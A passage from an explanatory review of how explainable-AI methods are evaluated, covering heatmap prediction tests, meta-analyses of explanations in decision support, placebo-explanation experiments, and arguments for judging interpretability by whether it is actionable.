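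| Leaves from two plant families | 70%, 77%, 79% | 83%, 89%, 82% (plain gradients) | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59%, 62%, 59% | 62%, 60%, 58% (plain gradients) | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Three methods were significantly better than no explanation on the husky task, and three were on the leaf task. No method helped on the fox task. The type of explanation accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores on the husky task and 4% on the leaf task. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods for the huskies but tied for best on the leaves, so a method's success on one task is poor evidence of how well it will do on another.

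Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the network uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If the heatmap marks the ears of both species, it doesn't show whether their size, shape or colour matters. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they marked looked alike in both classes. But there were only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could be responsible.

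### Whether explanations improve decisions

Most newer studies test whether people make better decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of earlier experiments. People did better with an AI system that gave explanations than with no support, but the explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's answers alone. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit of explanations may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

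Results vary between experiments. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 lay people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Explanations improved performance. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, in which all three kinds of explanation reliably helped. People were poor at this task on their own, so there was a lot of room for explanations to help.

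*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* had a less encouraging result. Clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, with an average error of 23.5 days. Seeing the AI's estimate reduced the error to 15.7 days, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce it further. The AI alone was off by 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy it. Some clinicians improved with explanations and others got worse. Those who improved tended to say the explanations had helped, so opinions were more informative here than in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

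An average can also hide a change in how people use the AI. In an invented example, the AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, people accept 70 of the 80 right answers and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so they get 82 right. With explanations, they trust the AI more, accepting 76 right answers and rejecting only six wrong ones. The total is still 82, but they catch half as many of the AI's errors. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues of 89 experiments, in which greater transparency had positive effects on error rates, speed and trust, but possibly also made people rely too much on a model when it was wrong.

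In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues think many experiments give people no chance to learn in which cases the AI is reliable. They re-analysed 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten of the studies included conditions with such feedback.

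Their measure, synergy, compares people using the AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI:

$$g\approx\frac{\text{mean score together}-\text{mean score of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

$g$ was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11) with explanations but no feedback and 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with both, although only 24 results contributed to the second estimate.

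Synergy can be negative even when explanations help. Suppose people score 70 alone, the AI scores 90 alone, and people score 82 when they see its answers and 85 when they also see explanations. The explanations add three points, but synergy is negative because 85 is below the AI's 90. The role of feedback is uncertain because none of the 74 studies varied it experimentally. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback.

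### What the comparison group should see

Studies of explanations can use very different comparison groups, and each one answers a different question.

| The comparison group gets | If people with explanations do better, then |
|---|---|
| No AI support | The AI's answers and explanations help as a package |
| The AI's answers | Adding the explanation helps |
| The AI's answers and how confident it is | The explanation helps more than a single number does |
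| The AI's answers and an empty explanation | The content of the explanation helps |

The choice of baseline can decide the result of a test with people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people and AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations were not significantly more useful than the AI's confidence scores.

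Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that nearly any explanation beats none on most measures, particularly satisfaction. If so, a study that compares its method only with no explanation proves very little. They tested their claim with chess puzzles about two tactics, forks and pins. Online participants practised on up to ten puzzles with advice from an AI assistant and then tried up to five without it.

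One group saw recommended moves without explanations. A second group got placebo explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they could already infer from the recommendation. A third group got useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment does not test any explanation algorithm.

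Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, and was on average slightly higher in the group without explanations. The experiment therefore does not support the main claim. Placebo explanations led to better results than no explanations on one measure, performance during practice. But in the final test, the average scores were 0.110 without explanations, 0.102 with placebos and 0.129 with useful explanations. Only the difference between useful explanations and placebos was significant.

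Shymanski and colleagues also count it as a success that people were equally satisfied with placebos and useful explanations. But these survey groups had only 32 and 35 people, so a difference would have had to be about half a standard deviation to reach significance. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the two are equally satisfying.

The test scores have problems too. The score for a puzzle is

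$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves}\times\text{seconds}}},$$

so a perfect solution in two moves and 50 seconds scores 0.1, the same as a solution that takes four moves, two of them mistakes, and 25 seconds. The researchers also discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because participants had left them incomplete, taken more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. These can be signs of carelessness, but also of not having learned anything.

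Other studies also support using a placebo group. Shymanski and colleagues cite a small 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations raised trust about as much as real ones. Colin and colleagues' control heatmaps were also a kind of placebo, and they did not noticeably improve prediction in any of the three tasks. Empty explanations may therefore affect people's trust in a system more than their understanding of it, and a placebo group lets researchers distinguish these effects.

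### Simple and expected explanations

A more basic objection is that studies with people favour explanations that are simple and match expectations over those that are faithful. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* reports a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for animal photographs without knowing which method had produced them. A prototype network won with 1,045 points, ahead of two other methods with 763 and 643. People's choices correlated with the features they had expected to matter, such as a zebra's stripes. Respondents had no way of knowing whether the network had used the stripes, although it may well have.

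This objection is strong against preference surveys but weaker against prediction tests, which compare people's answers with what the model does. Somebody who believes an attractive but false explanation should make bad predictions. Sometimes, though, a false explanation leads to good ones. The surrogate rejected tenants although the lender's model ignored housing, yet people who learned its rule would do very well on a prediction test that used typical applicants.

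Colin and colleagues found that the methods with the best faithfulness scores were often among the least useful to people. They consider this alarming for the field, but they measured faithfulness by deleting pixels, which can be misleading. A faithful heatmap can also be too complicated to learn from.

The usual reply is that the two kinds of test measure different things. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) treats understandability as independent of faithfulness, since an accurate explanation can still be unusable. The tree with 4,096 leaves, for example, might be unusable for a loan officer. The lender therefore needs one test to check that the explanation describes its model and another to check that loan officers can use it.

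### Judging explanations by what people do with them

Orgad and colleagues also judge interpretability research by whether it is actionable, meaning that its findings guide decisions that serve a goal outside interpretability, such as making a model safer or more accurate. They rate this by how concrete the proposed action is and how well it has been tested. A remark that a finding could help with fairness meets neither criterion. A proposal that the lender remove the postcode and retrain its model is concrete, and it counts as tested once the lender has done so and measured the effect on rejections.

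They also want researchers to compare such actions with ordinary alternatives, not just with other interpretability methods. Someone who changes a language model's behaviour by editing its internal features should show that this works better than rewording the prompt or training the model a little further.

Orgad and colleagues cite some impressive cases. Agia and colleagues traced which training demonstrations helped or harmed a robot's performance, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. These results were measured, but Orgad and colleagues chose them as successes, and they acknowledge that such cases are a small fraction of the literature.

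Other evidence in the paper is less favourable. In AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research have no decisive evidence yet that interpretability does better than the alternatives.

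Some researchers reject the standard. David Bau defends research driven by curiosity, arguing that nobody knows in advance which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is valuable and ask only that researchers keep track of what their findings make possible.

A successful action also doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was correct. If the lender removes the postcode and its decisions become fairer, the retraining alone may have caused the improvement. Orgad and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that a change works through the part of the model it targets and doesn't affect unrelated behaviour. The lender could first retrain the model with the postcode still included and check whether its decisions improve as much.
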